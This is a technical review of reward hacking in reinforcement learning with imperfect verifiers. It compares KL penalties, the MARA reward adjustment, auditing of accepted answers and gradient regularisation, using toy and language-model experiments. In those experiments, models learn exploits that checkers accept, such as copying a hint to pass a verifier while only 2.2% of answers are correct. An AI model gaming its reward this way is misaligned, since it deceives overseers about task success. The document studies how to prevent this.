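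Suppose that, for a given prompt, 30% of the reference model's answers are correct, 10% are exploits that the checker accepts, and the checker rejects the other 60%.

| β | Correct | Accepted exploit | Rejected | Exploit's share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 24% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | less than 0.01% | 25% |

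When an exploit earns the same reward as the correct answer, a stronger KL penalty makes both rarer in the same proportion. An exploit that the reference model produces a thousand times less often than the correct answer therefore stays a thousand times rarer after fine-tuning. The danger comes from exploits the reference model already produces often, such as a vague answer that a lenient verifier accepts.

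### Why the optimum can favour one output

The same arithmetic limits variety among good outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues identify two causes of diversity collapse in the objective. First, when rewards differ even slightly and the penalty is weak, the output with the highest reward comes to dominate. At a β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two outputs by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 2.6 × 10⁴³. Second, outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference model, so good but unusual outputs stay unusual.

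*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives every action the reference model can take a probability above zero. This seems to contradict the earlier result by ruling out this kind of collapse, but both results are correct because a probability of one in 10⁴³ is above zero and still negligible in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either answer. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's proportions, so training probably added to the collapse.

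*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward itself. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only keeps the policy near the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalised objective but raise the rewards of good, unusual outputs. Their method, MARA, picks the good output z that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good output y the reward

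r(z) + β · log( q(z)/q(y) )

where q is again the reference probability. In the odds formula, the added term exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good outputs become equally likely at the optimum. If y is 100 times rarer than z and β is 0.01, the added term is only 0.046. With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative writing prompts, MARA also raised the score from a reward model not used in training, from 1.28 to between 1.45 and 1.60, and improved most measures of variety. A third test, on models that design molecules, showed smaller gains.

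Both remedies assume that a high reward means a good output. If a flawed checker accepts a rare exploit, MARA would make that exploit as common as the correct answer, whereas the ordinary penalty would keep it less common.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* describes image generators that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures while scoring highly, and attributes this to biases in the reward model. This is compatible with the first of GX-Chen's two causes, because under a weak penalty even slightly higher rewards for bright images could determine which style remains.

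### When a wrong answer passes on many prompts

The pass/fail result describes the optimum for each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues studied the consequences in a toy problem small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems had the same wrong string but kept the number of checker errors fixed.

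Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong string. When all 64 problems shared one, the average share rose to 16.0%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half ended below the starting share. The pattern was much clearer with GRPO, where sharing one string across all problems raised the share by about 66 percentage points.

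This happens because an update for one problem also affects the others. Training on a problem where a string is rejected makes the model less likely to write that string on any problem, and training on one where it is accepted makes the model more likely to write it. The researchers confirmed this by giving every problem its own copy of the transformer, after which the number of problems sharing a string made almost no difference.

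A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's proportions of answers. This was harmful when each problem had its own wrong string. Raising β to 0.3 restored the original share of wrong answers among accepted ones and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. That share probably explains only part of the loss, since a model whose answers were all accepted would still have been right about 87% of the time. The rest presumably comes from rejected answers, because at this β the optimum raises the odds of acceptance only 28-fold. The penalty should help when training would otherwise make an error that is accepted on many problems more common.

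These results are also relevant to which checker errors to fix first. Li and colleagues trained a model with both kinds of error present and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared string and 0.909 after removing the separate strings. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The checker's own reward stayed above 0.97 in all of these runs, so it did not reveal the lower accuracy. The researchers planted the wrong strings during the model's initial training and have not tested the effect on a full-sized model.

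### What a verifier's scores cannot reveal

A penalty limits the size of a change in behaviour but not its direction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for pass/fail rewards, under the assumption that training follows the exact gradient and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If training starts from the reference model and the verifier initially accepts a share p₀ of answers, then

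KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

change in the probability of an accepted error ≤ √(KL/2)

With p₀ at 0.5 and β at 0.04, the KL divergence can reach 12.5 nats, and the second limit, on the change in probability, is 2.5. A probability cannot change by more than 1 anyway, so this limit has no effect. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require a β of 25. The same inequality applies to correct answers, so their probability could not rise by more than 10 points either. These are worst-case limits, and a much weaker penalty may work well in a particular run.

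Their second argument is that training logs alone cannot show which of the answers a verifier accepts are exploits. Suppose the verifier accepts two groups of answers, A and B. In one case, A is correct and B is an exploit, and in the other the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same scores in both cases, so training and its logs are identical. Any method that relies only on those logs must then make the same updates in both. If it suppresses B, it removes exploits in the first case and correct answers in the second. No such method, including a KL penalty computed from a fixed reference model, can therefore guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. The argument does not apply if other knowledge about the task rules out one of the two cases.

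Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

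The pass/fail optimum would have kept correct answers and exploits about equally common, so practical training can be far worse than the optimum implies. Part of the reason is that, without a penalty, whichever accepted answer is already more common tends to grow faster. In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind, the log of the exploit's odds against the correct answer changes at the rate

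(1 − acceptance rate) × (probability of exploit − probability of correct answer)

A small early lead for the exploit therefore tends to widen until the model produces almost nothing that the verifier rejects.

The remedy that worked used new information about which accepted answers were correct. The researchers audited accepted answers and added a correction that made the exploits they found less likely. They adjusted the correction so that, to a first approximation, it did not slow the growth in acceptance, so the probability taken from exploits went to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Held-out scores for images can supply similar information, as long as they do not share the proxy's flaws.

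### False positives from a vision-language judge

Expert demonstrations can show how often a robot's reward is wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* used clips from three demonstrations to measure a vision-language judge's errors on a task that involved placing a can. The judge reported success in 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and in all of those in which it was finished. In the paper's assembly task, which the agent never completed, every reward for success was a false positive.

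Demo2Reward improves the judge's instructions without changing its parameters. A second vision-language model proposes a new wording, and the method keeps it if the judge then does better on the clips. Avoiding false positives counts 100 times as much as recognising successes. For the can task, the best wording reduced false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but with it the judge recognised only 68.8% of successes.

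Missing some successes to avoid false positives is usually a good trade. If the judge misses some successes, completing the task earns less on average but is still the only way to earn reward. A false positive lets the agent earn reward without completing the task, which is often easier. But the 0% figure comes from clips of successful demonstrations, and an agent in training may do things that no demonstration contains.

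The trained policies are better evidence. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate for a policy trained with a hand-defined test of success. These experiments do not compare training with and without a KL penalty, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty would have reduced the exploitation. But even an agent held close to its starting behaviour would have received reward for unfinished work.

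### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation tries to avoid exploits without any new information about correctness. Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient of the average reward:

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of average reward‖²

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty, which steers training towards flat regions, where a small change in the model's parameters barely changes the reward. In these regions, the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different rewards. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a difference must be an error in the proxy, so flat regions should contain fewer of these errors.

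The proof assumes that outputs are continuous and normally distributed around a mean. This assumption fits a denoising step in a flow-matching image generator better than text, but all the experiments used text. The researchers estimated the extra term by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient and computing the gradient again. This raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

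The methods were compared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are true accuracy. For GSM8K, the reward for correctness came from either an exact rule or a language model judge. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5 | AlpacaFarm, 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, 3 | GSM8K rule, 0.5 | GSM8K rule, 1.5 | GSM8K judge, 0.5 | GSM8K judge, 1.5 |
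|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation had the best score in every column. The KL penalty's effect depended on the reward: it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points with the exact rule, but raised the larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5% with the judge. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, the judge's score rose while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags.

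Gradient regularisation did not always perform best. The researchers repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different reward models. With the most accurate one, resetting the reference model did slightly better than gradient regularisation. On GSM8K, the more accurate answers followed the required format slightly less well. On AlpacaFarm, resets did worse than a fixed reference model for two of the three model sizes.

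Ackermann and colleagues warn that the reward can also be wrong in a flat region, in which case their penalty could encourage reward hacking. Moya and colleagues give the extreme example of a verifier that accepts every answer. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the penalty has no effect, however many answers are wrong. The penalty could also fail to correct a broad bias in an image reward, such as one towards saturated colours, as could Kim and Sim's search over slightly altered images.
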